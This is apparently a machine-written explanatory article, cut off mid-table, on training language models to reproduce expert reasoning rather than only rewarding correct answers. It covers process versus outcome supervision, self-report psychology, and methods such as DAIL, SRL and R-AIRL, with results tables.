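# Training Language Models to Reproduce Expert Reasoning Instead of Maximising Task Accuracy

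## Training for right answers and training for expert reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers can train such a model to solve problems in two ways. They can reward it whenever its final answer is right, regardless of how it reached that answer, or they can train it to work through each problem as a human expert did. Medicine is a common setting for the second approach. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MedCaseReasoning* that physicians must be able to defend their reasoning as well as their diagnosis, since faulty reasoning can lead to mismanaged care even when the diagnosis is correct.

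### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple, interconnected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what the model writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains training as repeatedly adjusting the weights using examples. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and anyone who opens the file that stores them sees only numbers.

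The text that a user submits is the prompt. The model reads it as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the response and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the probability of the whole response is a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

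A developer can change the response by changing the weights $\theta$ or the prompt $x$ in the formula. Ordinary training changes the weights.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or "chain of thought", before they answer. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the trace can hold partial results that later steps use.

After training a model on large amounts of general text, developers refine it with two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts paired with the responses they want, and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. These responses can be expert demonstrations, which are solved examples that record the expert's steps as well as the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a rule or a judge gives each one a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the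 weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without example responses, as long as there is a way to score the model's own.

One widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

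Training makes a response more probable if its $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Only differences in reward within the group matter, so the model learns nothing from a question if every response earns the same reward.

### Three objectives

The techniques leave open what to reward, and there are three main candidates.

**Matching the expert.** The developer treats the expert's written solution as the target. With supervised fine-tuning, this means minimising

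$$L(\theta) = -\sum \log p_\theta(\text{expert's steps and answer} \mid \text{problem})$$

over all the demonstrations. The quantity is small when the model gives high probability to the expert's exact words. A looser version uses reinforcement learning: Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model at each step according to how closely its text resembles the expert's text for that step. In either version, a step earns credit for resembling what the expert wrote.

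**Producing steps that a judge finds correct.** Here the model writes its own solution and a judge scores each step $z_t$ in the light of the problem $x$ and the steps before it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the total as

$$R_{\text{steps}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_1, \dots, z_t)$$

The judge may be a person, another model or a program. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps of model-written mathematics as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and trained a second model to predict the labels. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so one bad step could give the whole solution a low score. They used this judge to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Human labels are unnecessary when a program can do the checking.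 Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, compared a model's claims about chess positions with the output of a chess engine.

**Producing the right final answer.** The reward ignores the steps:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Outcome supervision rewards a model for getting the right answer, however it reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, adding one further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, although nobody had shown it how to reason. DeepSeek left the reasoning steps unsupervised because, it argues, a model trained to copy human reasoning cannot do better than its human examples.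 Where answers are easy to check, outcome supervision also needs little human input, only a few tokens per problem instead of a full written solution.

The first two objectives are usually both called "process supervision". *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses "process-based" for both copying human-written solutions and rewarding steps that people have marked correct. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an early argument for process supervision from the research organisation Ought, also groups "demonstrations and feedback" together. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), however, classes supervised fine-tuning as outcome supervision. A reader therefore cannot tell from the phrase "process supervision" alone whether the steps had to be correct or had to match the expert's.

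The difference matters whenever a problem has more than one sound solution. Grading for correctness can give full marks to a solution the expert never considered, while comparing it with the expert's text gives it few or none. For example, *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) scored medical models partly on the alternative diagnoses they discussed. If the physicians had cited alternatives and the model left them out, it scored zero on that criterion, even where the alternatives were easy to exclude.

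### An invented case

The following case is made up, and deliberately simple.

A 54-year-old man comes to hospital with sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain. He had a knee replacement ten days ago. His left calf is swollen and tender, and his chest X-ray is clear. An ultrasound shows that the right side of his heart is enlarged and straining while the left side pumps normally. A heart scan a month earlier was normal. The correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs.

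The expert gives three reasons. Recent surgery makes clots more likely. The swollen calf suggests a clot in a leg vein, from which pieces can travel to the lungs. The clear X-ray makes pneumonia and a collapsed lung less likely.

Three models receive the same case.

- **Model A** writes that breathlessness with sharp chest pain always means pulmonary embolism, and gives that diagnosis. The generalisation is false, since many conditions cause both symptoms. It is a shortcut that happens to work here.
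- **Model B** writes all three of the expert's reasons and then concludes that the patient has pneumonia, which its own third reason argues against.
- **Model C** mentions none of the expert's reasons. It writes that the right side of the heart is straining while the left is healthy, so the trouble probably lies in the flow of blood through the lungs; that the earlier scan was normal, so the strain is new; and that a clot is the likeliest cause of new strain with sudden breathlessness. It diagnoses pulmonary embolism.

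The diagnosis counts as the last step of each trace. Every step from the first serious mistake onwards is scored as incorrect, the rule Uesato and colleagues used for mathematics.

| | Expert's reasons matched | Steps judged correct | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The expert-matching column ranks model B first, although its patient would get the wrong treatment. Model B still leads if the expert's diagnosis counts as a fourth item to match, which gives models A, B and C scores of 1, 3 and 1 out of 4. Neither this column nor the final-answer column distinguishes model A's false generalisation from model C's sound argument, and only the judged steps separate all three models.

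If the three traces were responses from a single model under GRPO, the final-answer reward would give A, B and C $A_i$ values of about +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71, so training would make both the shortcut and the sound alternative more probable. Rewarding the share of the expert's reasons reverses the signs, giving −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71. Rewarding the share of correct steps gives −1.37, +0.39 and +0.98. Model B's trace still becomes somewhat more probable under that last rule, despite its wrong diagnosis, because three of its four steps are good. A stricter rule that rewards a trace only if every step is correct would make only model C's trace more probable.

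### Four properties

The case makes it possible to define four properties that people easily run together when they talk about "good reasoning".

- **Accuracy** is whether the final answer is correct.
- **Fidelity** is how closely the model's trace matches the steps an expert gave for the same problem; the first column of scores above is a simple version of reasoning recall, the measure that Wu and colleagues use.
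- **Validity** is whether each step in the trace is correct and follows from what precedes it.
- **Causal faithfulness** is whether the written steps actually influence the answer that the model gives.

Model A gets the right answer, but its trace has neither fidelity nor validity. Model B's trace has full fidelity but is invalid as a whole, and its answer is wrong. Model C gets the right answer through a valid trace that has no fidelity.

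Validity needs a looser definition outside mathematics. In a proof, sound steps from true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Diagnosis rarely offers that guarantee, so *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) requires only that each inference be clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point. A medical trace can therefore be valid and still end in a wrong diagnosis. If a later scan of the patient's lungs showed a rare condition and no clot, model C's answer would be inaccurate, but its reasoning would still be defensible.

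Reading a trace can't establish causal faithfulness, so the table doesn't cover it. Model C might have chosen its answer from the word "breathless" and then written a plausible argument for it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this, which is to change a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes. If someone edited model C's trace so that the heart scan came out normal, and the model still answered "pulmonary embolism" with the same confidence, the line about the scan probably had little effect on the answer.

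Real models show some of the same differences between accuracy and quality of reasoning. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained only on final answers with one trained to copy human solutions to school mathematics problems. The two gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time, but 19.8% of the first model's correct answers came with a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. (The human raters often disagreed, and the plausible ranges for these last two figures overlap.) One faulty trace contains the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the right number of face masks. Kim and colleagues found a sharper contrast in chess. Training one model on final moves alone raised its share of best moves from 21% to 53%, but increased the error in its written estimates of who was winning by almost half.

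Clean training material does not prevent models from giving correct answers with invalid reasoning traces. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models only on valid solutions to artificial arithmetic problems, using a format that lets a program check each solution line by line. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces almost always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace.

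*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It scored ten models on hospital cases and found a correlation of 0.85 between their diagnosis and reasoning scores, so models like A or B must be fairly unusual in that setting. The correlation probably overstates the link, though, because a high reasoning score required a close match with the expert panel's reasoning, and a justification for the wrong diagnosis can hardly match the panel's justification for the right one. A model like C would also lose marks for its reasoning under that rule.

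It is still unclear what real models learn from training on expert reasoning. A model that reproduces an expert's reasons may have learned how the expert weighs evidence, or only how experts write. It is also unclear how to measure fidelity to expert reasoning, since two people can give the same reason in quite different words and an expert may leave out reasons that seemed too obvious to record.

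The third concerns where the learning is stored. With all three objectives, as described here, it is stored in the weights, which no one can read. Prompt optimisation keeps the weights fixed and improves a model's score by rewriting its instructions, so what it learns takes the form of sentences that anyone can read. Those sentences may still not help a person to predict, explain and correct what the model does, in which case they would be no easier to understand than weights in any useful sense.

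## What a written expert solution contains and what copying it teaches

Training a model to match an expert in practice means training it on text the expert wrote, which may differ from the thinking that produced the answer. How well people can report their own thinking therefore affects what a model can learn from an expert's solution, and psychologists have argued about this ability since the 1970s.

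### Whether people can report how they think

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their account, someone who explains a decision usually picks a cause that seems plausible given their general beliefs about causes, even if this feels like remembering.

In an experiment published in 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually put a cord in motion as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the moving cord afterwards, even under persistent questioning.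 When Maier gave some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one, all of them credited the useless hint.

A later experiment more closely resembles an expert explaining a judgement. Participants read a job application in which the experimenters had varied several facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then reported how each fact had affected their opinion of her. For how much they liked her, their reports correlated −0.31 with the facts' true effects. For how intelligent they thought she was, the correlation was 0.94, but people who guessed the effects without reading the application reached 0.98. An accurate explanation is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. An expert's explanation might likewise be right because the expert knows the theory of the field, whether or not that theory guided the decision.

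Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of verbal reports depends on what the researcher asks and when. People who think aloud while they work report the contents of short-term memory, which holds whatever they are attending to. People who explain themselves later have to search long-term memory, and they fill the gaps by inference. Many of the studies in the 1977 review asked for things that participants could not have remembered, such as why they had behaved differently from people in another group. Reports made during a task are much more accurate. In one card-sorting experiment, people said where they would put each card and then put it somewhere else on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that, in Maier's results, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step had mentioned the hint.

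Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their studies did not rule out accurate reports, for instance from people interrupted in mid-thought. Ericsson and Simon accepted that even good reports leave things out. Later critics have not settled the matter. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review selective, while Jäkel and Schreiber, in *Introspection in Problem Solving*, want researchers to embrace introspection. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) says that the 1977 review was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies, but that no experimental research programme was continuing its work.

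### The texts that models learn from

Neither side of this dispute gives much reason to treat a typical training text as a record of the expert's thinking. Experts usually write such texts after they have done the thinking, and for other people to read.

Writing a solution for teaching means putting thoughts into words for another person, which Ericsson and Simon note takes extra processing because the speaker has to find terms the listener will understand. Writers also leave out whatever they expect the reader to supply. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) calls these omissions "didactic shortcuts". A typical example is "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain", followed by the result. A student can fill in the algebra, but a model that copies the sentence learns to state results without working them out.

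Reports written after the outcome is known have a different weakness. Wu and colleagues, for example, take their medical cases from published case reports, whose authors already know the diagnosis and can select the findings that point to it. The expert in the invented embolism case might have spent ten minutes suspecting a heart attack, and the report could omit this. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped the longer people wait to give them.

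The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people can perform skilled activities without being able to describe what they are doing. Ericsson and Simon largely agree, noting that chess grandmasters who recognise a good move at once tend not to mention what led them to it, and that people say less about any process they have repeated until it became automatic. An expert's written solution may therefore omit the parts of the task that the expert does best.

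It is safer to read an expert's written solution as an argument for the answer than as a record of how the expert found it. The argument can still be worth copying, since a reader can check it. But reproducing it faithfully is not enough to show that a model thinks like an expert. Reproducing transcripts of experts thinking aloud would be better evidence, although the transcripts would still omit whatever the experts do automatically.

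### Copying a text token by token

For a single solution, with $x$ as the problem and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ as the expert's tokens, the fine-tuning loss is a sum over tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the expert in the embolism case wrote "The swollen calf suggests a clot." Here are some invented probabilities for the last four tokens, with natural logarithms:

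| Expert's token | Model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| suggests | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| a | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| clot | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Total | 0.016 (product) | 4.135 |

More than half the loss comes from "clot". The average loss per token is 1.034. Its exponential, 2.8, is the text's perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model.

The training algorithm then reduces the loss. Suppose the model's only candidates at the position of "clot" are "clot" (0.10), "strain" (0.60) and "infection" (0.30). The model gets these probabilities by computing a score for each candidate, exponentiating the scores and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The loss falls fastest if the score of the expert's word rises in proportion to 1 minus its probability, while every other score falls in proportion to its own probability. A step of size 1 therefore adds 0.90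 to the score for "clot" and subtracts 0.60 and 0.30 from the other two. The new probabilities are 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28, and the loss on this token drops from 2.303 to 1.176. Real training changes the model's weights instead of the scores, so a correction on one case also shifts predictions on others, which is how a model can learn something general from an example.

The formula does not separate the expert's reasoning from the expert's wording. If the expert wrote "clot", the loss penalises the model for predicting "thrombus", even though the two words mean nearly the same thing. The total loss can fall because the model learned some medicine or because it learned that this expert often writes "suggests", and the total does not show which.

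### What happens after the model's first mistake

During training, the model predicts each token from the expert's preceding tokens, but on a new problem it has to continue from its own. If it drops a minus sign in the second line, it has to write the third line from an error that no expert solution in the training set contains, so another mistake becomes more likely.

A simple calculation gives the worst case. Suppose a solution has $T$ steps, the model has a chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and every step after the first mistake is also wrong. Then

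$$\text{expected wrong steps} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 2.1 wrong steps for a 20-step solution and 8.2 for a 40-step one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the worst case. A model that recovered immediately from every mistake would average only 0.2 and 0.4 wrong steps. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier work that reduced this quadratic growth to linear by using a simulator to collect more expert demonstrations.

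Language models will often do better than the bound, because their general training text contains plenty of mistakes and corrections. Expert solutions add few such examples because, as Mendes and colleagues observe, they lack the backtracking and self-correction that reasoning models (models trained to write long traces before answering) use to recover from mistakes.

### An early case: copying an algorithm

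Most of the difficulties with self-reports disappear if the expert is a computer program whose every step can be inspected. Yang and colleagues studied this case in 2022 under the name "procedure cloning". Their work is now dated, since they trained purpose-built networks to navigate mazes, control simulated robots and play simple games.

The expert in the maze experiments was breadth-first search, an algorithm that explores outwards from the starting square until it reaches the goal and then traces the path back to find the best first move. Ordinary imitation learning keeps only the maze $s$ and the move $a$. Procedure cloning also keeps snapshots $c_0, \dots, c_L$ of the search as it spreads, and minimises

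$$-\log p(a \mid c_0, \dots, c_L, s) - \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p(c_\ell \mid c_0, \dots, c_{\ell-1}, s) - \log p(c_0 \mid s)$$

This is the same fine-tuning loss, with snapshots in place of the expert's written steps. The network that had learned the search reached the goal in every maze with a new layout. Ordinary imitation never reached it in the larger of these mazes, despite succeeding on nearly all of its training mazes, so it had learned moves that did not carry over. Training another network to predict the search as a side task, without basing its move on the prediction, helped in small mazes but not in large ones. On a task in which two robot arms sweep particles into bowls, the gain was smaller, from 78.2% to 83.9%.

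appliedAI, a German AI institute, points out in a commentary that the method needs an expert able to reveal its steps, and that nothing guarantees that the copied reasoning determines the action. The second objection has less force in the mazes, where the network reads its move directly off the last predicted snapshot. It applies fully to language models, which can draw on the problem as well as the trace when they write an answer.

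Yang and colleagues suggest that one could simply ask a human demonstrator for their thought process. However, a person's explanation may be incomplete and may not be what led to the decision, whereas a search algorithm's snapshots are complete and did produce the move.

### Correct human text against flawed model text

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether correct steps are all that matters in training solutions. If they were, solutions written by careful people should be the best training material. The study compared small open models trained on three sets of solutions: correct ones written by people, ones from a larger model that reached the right answer, and ones from the same larger model that reached a wrong answer. The benchmarks were competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (MBPP). The table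 gives the best accuracy each model reached during training.

| Model (billions of weights) | Benchmark | Human-written | Model-written, right answer | Model-written, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2) | MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | MATH | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5) | MATH | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| Gemma-2 (2) | GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% |
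| Gemma-2 (2) | MBPP | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | MBPP | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5) | MBPP | 28% | 47% | 45% |

In most rows, models scored higher after training on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer than after training on correct human solutions. The exception is Qwen on mathematics, which already solved 53% of the MATH problems before this training. Some of the smaller differences are unreliable because the table reports the best result, as chosen by score on the test problems. Averaged over all runs, Llama scored 15% on MATH with the wrong-answer solutions and 17% with the human ones, but the large gaps on GSM8K remain after averaging.

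A solution with a wrong final answer could still be mostly sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the larger model's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four contained faulty reasoning. One of these counted the same combinations of school courses more than once and still reached the correct total of nine.

Chandra and colleagues propose that the human solutions did worse because they are less like the text the model would itself produce. At the start of training, Gemma's average loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 on the model-written ones. To test the explanation, the researchers told the larger model to paraphrase the human solutions, keeping them correct and adding no new details. Training on the paraphrases raised the small Gemma model's score on MATH from 17% to 20%. It raised a 9-billion-weight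 version's score from 30% to 37%, more than any other training set did.

This is good evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't show that the cause is distance from the model's own text. The paraphrases reduced perplexity only slightly, from 3.996 to 3.873. In one example from the paper, the paraphrase also includes the formula for the area of a circle, which the human author had used without stating, and ends with the answer in the format the prompt requested. Either change might help a small model.

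Closeness to Gemma's own text is also not enough. The larger model also wrote solutions full of invented formulas, which were as close to Gemma's text as the good ones, measured by starting loss. Gemma scored 18% when these made up a quarter of the training set, about the same as with human solutions, and 8% when they made up all of it.

Results for another kind of training text suggest that its value depends on the model being trained. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on the same 1,000 high-quality traces. One model's average mathematics score fell from 59.3% to 51.4%, while the other three improved by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points. The model that got worse had started with the highest score, so it had the most room to fall.

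All these experiments measured accuracy, so they give developers who only want right answers a reason to prefer model-written solutions, at least for small models. The paraphrasing result is more useful to a developer who wants the expert's reasons and so can't simply replace the expert. It suggests that a developer can change the form of an expert's solution while keeping its content.

### Filling in what the expert left out

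Mendes and colleagues developed this idea into Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), a method for problems that the model almost never solves. The model learns little from outcome supervision on these problems, because responses that all fail get the same reward.

DAIL begins by rewriting each expert solution. It gives a frozen copy of the model, the "teacher", the problem and the expert's solution, and prompts it to solve the problem as if for the first time, derive every intermediate result and never mention the expert's solution. In one geometry problem, the expert had skipped the proof that an angle is acute, and the rewritten version includes it. For one model, the rewritten solutions averaged four times the length of the originals.

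Reasoning models need a different procedure because they tend to mention the expert's solution even when instructed not to. For them, the model being trained (the "student") proposes each token without seeing that solution. If the teacher gives the token a probability of at least 0.8, it is kept; otherwise, the teacher replaces it.

Rewriting introduces a new fault because the teacher has the answer in its prompt and can force a derivation to reach it. In one case it obtained a result with an irrational part and dropped that part to match the known answer. Mendes and colleagues call such moves "rationalization shortcuts". The ordinary fine-tuning loss gives them the same weight as sound steps. Models trained with that loss, on either the original or the rewritten solutions, scored best on the training problems and did worse on new ones.

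DAIL therefore uses a contrastive objective, which pulls the student towards one model and pushes it away from another. The model to avoid is a further frozen copy whose prompt contains the expert's intermediate results and any final answer, but none of the argument between them. It tends to jump from one result to the next. At each token, the student minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher}) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{shortcut model})$$

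where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. Mendes and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1, which makes the push gentle. Suppose the teacher is evenly split between a token that begins a derivation and a token that jumps to the result, and the shortcut model gives the jump a probability of 0.9. The student's best choice is then about 0.56 for the derivation and 0.44 for the jump.

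The push also accounts for the smaller part of the gain. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard competition problems, the untrained model solved 41% given 128 attempts at each. The pull towards the teacher alone raised this to 44%, and the full objective, which adds the push, raised it to 46%. Matching all of the teacher's probabilities helps even without the push, so much of the harm from plain imitation may come from copying one sampled text token by token.

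### What fewer than 1,000 solutions achieved

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. The table shows the chance of at least one correct answer in one attempt and in 128 attempts.

| Benchmark | 1 attempt, before | 1 attempt, after | 128 attempts, before | 128 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
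| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

After training on only 417 examples, the model solved seven more of the 60 AIME problems within 128 attempts. Training with GRPO on the same problems led to one more being solved. But accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, and it fell on two of the three benchmarks. The gain therefore helps a mathematician who can check 128 answers with a program, but not a patient with chest pain, who needs the first diagnosis to be right.

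A second experiment used 669 olympiad proofs written by a coach of the US team. Outcome supervision could not have used them because a proof has no final answer to check. Reasoning models trained on these proofs matched their earlier performance with about half as many tokens. DAIL did not raise the overall score on a hard set of health questions, which stayed at 0.16, and it did not improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker mathematical model. The student apparently needs enough skill to fill in the gaps in the expert's solutions correctly.

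### Whether the expanded trace is still the expert's

Mendes and colleagues also tried an older method in which the model receives only the final answer and writes its own justification for it. Training on those justifications made the model worse, so the expert's intermediate steps must contribute information to the rewritten solution that the final answer alone does not.

Most of a rewritten solution, however, is the model's text. If the rewrite is four times as long as the original, at least three quarters of it is new, and the new part consists of steps the expert didn't write down. The expert presumably took some of these steps for granted, but might have done others differently or, as with the discarded irrational part, rejected them. The source isn't always a single expert either. For the 417 competition problems, the teacher's prompt often contained several people's solutions joined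 together. With the reasoning models, the student drafted the text itself, and training used only the first 256 tokens of each rewritten solution.

The answer also depends on how one measures fidelity. A rewritten solution that keeps all the expert's reasons has a reasoning recall of 100%, however much the model has added. A measure that also penalised additions would give the same text a much lower score, even if every addition were correct. A more direct check would be to ask the olympiad coach which of the added steps in the rewritten proofs are sound, and which the coach had in mind when writing the originals.

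## Rewarding a model for reasoning as the expert does

Fine-tuning on expert text, whether original or rewritten, trains a model on solutions that come largely from someone else. A developer can instead let the model write its own solutions and use the expert's solutions only to score them. Training then covers the model's habits and mistakes, and the model can use its own words wherever the scoring allows.

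The model learns more or less of the expert's reasoning depending on what the scoring compares. The four methods below compare steps, whole traces, final answers and actions respectively. All four research groups trained models with at most 8 billion weights, so their results may not hold for much larger models.

### Comparing steps

Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), the method of Deng and colleagues, cuts each expert solution into steps and turns the steps into exercises. Each exercise gives the model the problem and the expert's solution up to some point, and asks for the next step only. The model writes a monologue, which the prompt compares to scratch paper, and then the step itself. The reward compares that step with the expert's as two strings of characters:

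$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$T$ is the combined length of the two strings and $M$ is the number of matching characters. A program finds $M$ by looking for the longest run of characters that the strings share, then searching for further matches on either side of it. Identical steps score 1, steps with nothing in common score 0, and a response in the wrong format scores −1. GRPO then adjusts the weights as usual.

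Deng and colleagues do not score the monologue, so that the model can develop its own style of thinking while its visible steps follow the expert's strategy. The monologue can contain any reasoning, even wrong reasoning, as long as the step that follows resembles the expert's.

String similarity is quick to compute and needs no judge, but it ignores meaning. Suppose the expert's step in the embolism case is "The swollen calf suggests a clot." A model that writes "The swollen calf suggests a thrombus." scores 60/70, or 0.86, while one that writes "The swollen calf suggests no clot." scores 64/67, or 0.96, although it contradicts the expert. Mathematical steps leave less room for synonyms, but a wrong sign still lowers the score very little.

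The main experiment used about 1,000 hard mathematics problems with solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's full reasoning traces | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's final solutions | 16.3 |
| Outcome supervision | 24.5 |
| Outcome supervision, starting partway through R1's solutions | 26.6 |
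| Similarity reward for the whole solution at once | 25.9 |
| SRL | 27.6 |
| SRL, then outcome supervision | 28.3 |

Fine-tuning made the model much worse, outcome supervision left its score about the same, and SRL improved it by three points. SRL's gain may be smaller than reported, because the seven individual scores that Deng and colleagues list for it average 26.9, not 27.6, so one of the printed figures must be wrong. At 26.9, SRL would barely beat the method that starts the model partway through an expert solution and rewards only the final answer. The gain also depends on discarding exercises on which the model's eight attempts earn nearly the same reward. Without this filter, SRL scored 24.7, no better than the untrained model.

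The results in software engineering look stronger. The expert's "action" at each step is a command, such as a file search, and the explanation around it is not scored. When told which files to edit, the SRL model fixed 14.8% of the bugs in a standard benchmark, compared with 5.8% for its starting model and 8.4% for a fine-tuned model from another group. That group used different training examples, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

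The expert was a language model in both experiments, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for software. The prompt also gave the model being trained the title of the expert's next step, which Deng and colleagues found made SRL work better. Every exercise starts from the expert's earlier steps, so the model never practises continuing after its own wrong step, which is when plain imitation tends to fail.

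### Inferring the reward from examples

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a scoring rule, or reward, from the expert's behaviour instead of using one that somebody chose, such as string similarity. It searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be close to the best possible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inferring the reward could help with tasks such as analytical writing, where good examples are plentiful but nobody can write a program to check the result.

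The inverse problem has too many solutions. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, including the expert's. Practical methods therefore look for a reward that ranks the expert's examples above the learner's current attempts. They train the learner on that reward, collect its new attempts, and repeat. The component that assigns the reward, called a critic, is usually a second neural network.

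### Comparing whole traces

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to reasoning traces. They call their method R-AIRL, and its objective is

$$\max_{\phi} \min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R_\phi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[R_\phi(y)]$$

Here $R_\phi(y)$ is the critic's score for a trace $y$, $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights, $\theta$ for the model's, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the expert's or the model's traces. Training the critic widens the gap between the two averages, while training the model narrows it. The model can narrow the gap only by writing traces that the critic scores highly.

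Taken literally, this objective makes the critic mark down everything the model writes. Fanconi and colleagues point out that a critic can do that by recognising the expert's style, without learning anything about reasoning. They therefore train it to tell good traces from bad ones, and build the two sets as follows:

- The good set contains the expert's traces and every model trace whose final answer agrees with the expert's.
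- The bad set contains model traces with a different answer, and copies of the expert's traces with planted mistakes. For school mathematics, a program flips signs, changes numbers or swaps the final answer with an earlier result. For the other subjects, a language model writes a plausible argument for each wrong option.

At each token, the critic estimates the probability $D$ that the trace belongs to the good set. The reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about +2.2, 0.5 gives 0 and 0.1 gives about −2.2. Fanconi and colleagues computed this reward at the last token only, at every fifteenth token and at every token. In each case they averaged the rewards over the trace before applying GRPO. Training therefore uses one number per trace and does not single out the step that lowered it.

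They trained three models on questions from school mathematics (GSM8K), general science and professional subjects (MMLU-Pro), and medical examinations (MedReason). The table compares fine-tuning with R-AIRL when the reward comes only at the end. The last column shows the models' results with outcome supervision based on the true answers.

| Questions | Model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL, end only | True-answer reward |
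|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
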